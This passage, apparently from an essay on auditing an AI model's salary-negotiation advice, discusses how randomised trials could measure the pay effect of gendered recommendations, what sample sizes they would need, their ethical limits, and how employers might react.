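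Many users will ignore the advice or follow it only in part. Suppose the man's version recommends $6,000 more, and women who see it ask for $2,400 more on average and receive $1,200 more. The advice is then worth $1,200 to the average woman who sees it. Dividing $1,200 by $2,400 gives a return of 50 cents for each extra dollar requested, but this assumes that the advice affected pay only through the request. The 50-cent figure would be wrong if the man's version also made women bargain more confidently or ask for equity.

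The same design could estimate the best ask for a group by randomising the recommended figure and finding which one produced the highest average result. This would take a very large sample. In the illustrative negotiation, a man who asks for $130,000 instead of $120,000 gains only $1,250 on average, but his own result is either the full amount he asks for or his $80,000 fallback. An experiment would need about 4,400 men at each figure to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and about four times as many if the advice changed only half of the users' requests. Small errors around the best ask are hard to detect because they barely lower the average result, so a rough estimate would still be good enough for most users.

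Researchers can't ethically recommend a figure they expect to harm someone, so they could test only figures a competent adviser might give. A trial with a few thousand users also wouldn't show what happens when millions follow the same advice, because employers who expect higher requests may make lower first offers.

Such a trial would take months, and the developer might replace the model before it ended. But the estimated effect of asking for higher pay would still be useful, because it depends on how employers react and not on which model gave the advice. Auditors could use it to judge the next model's recommendations as long as the job market stayed roughly the same.
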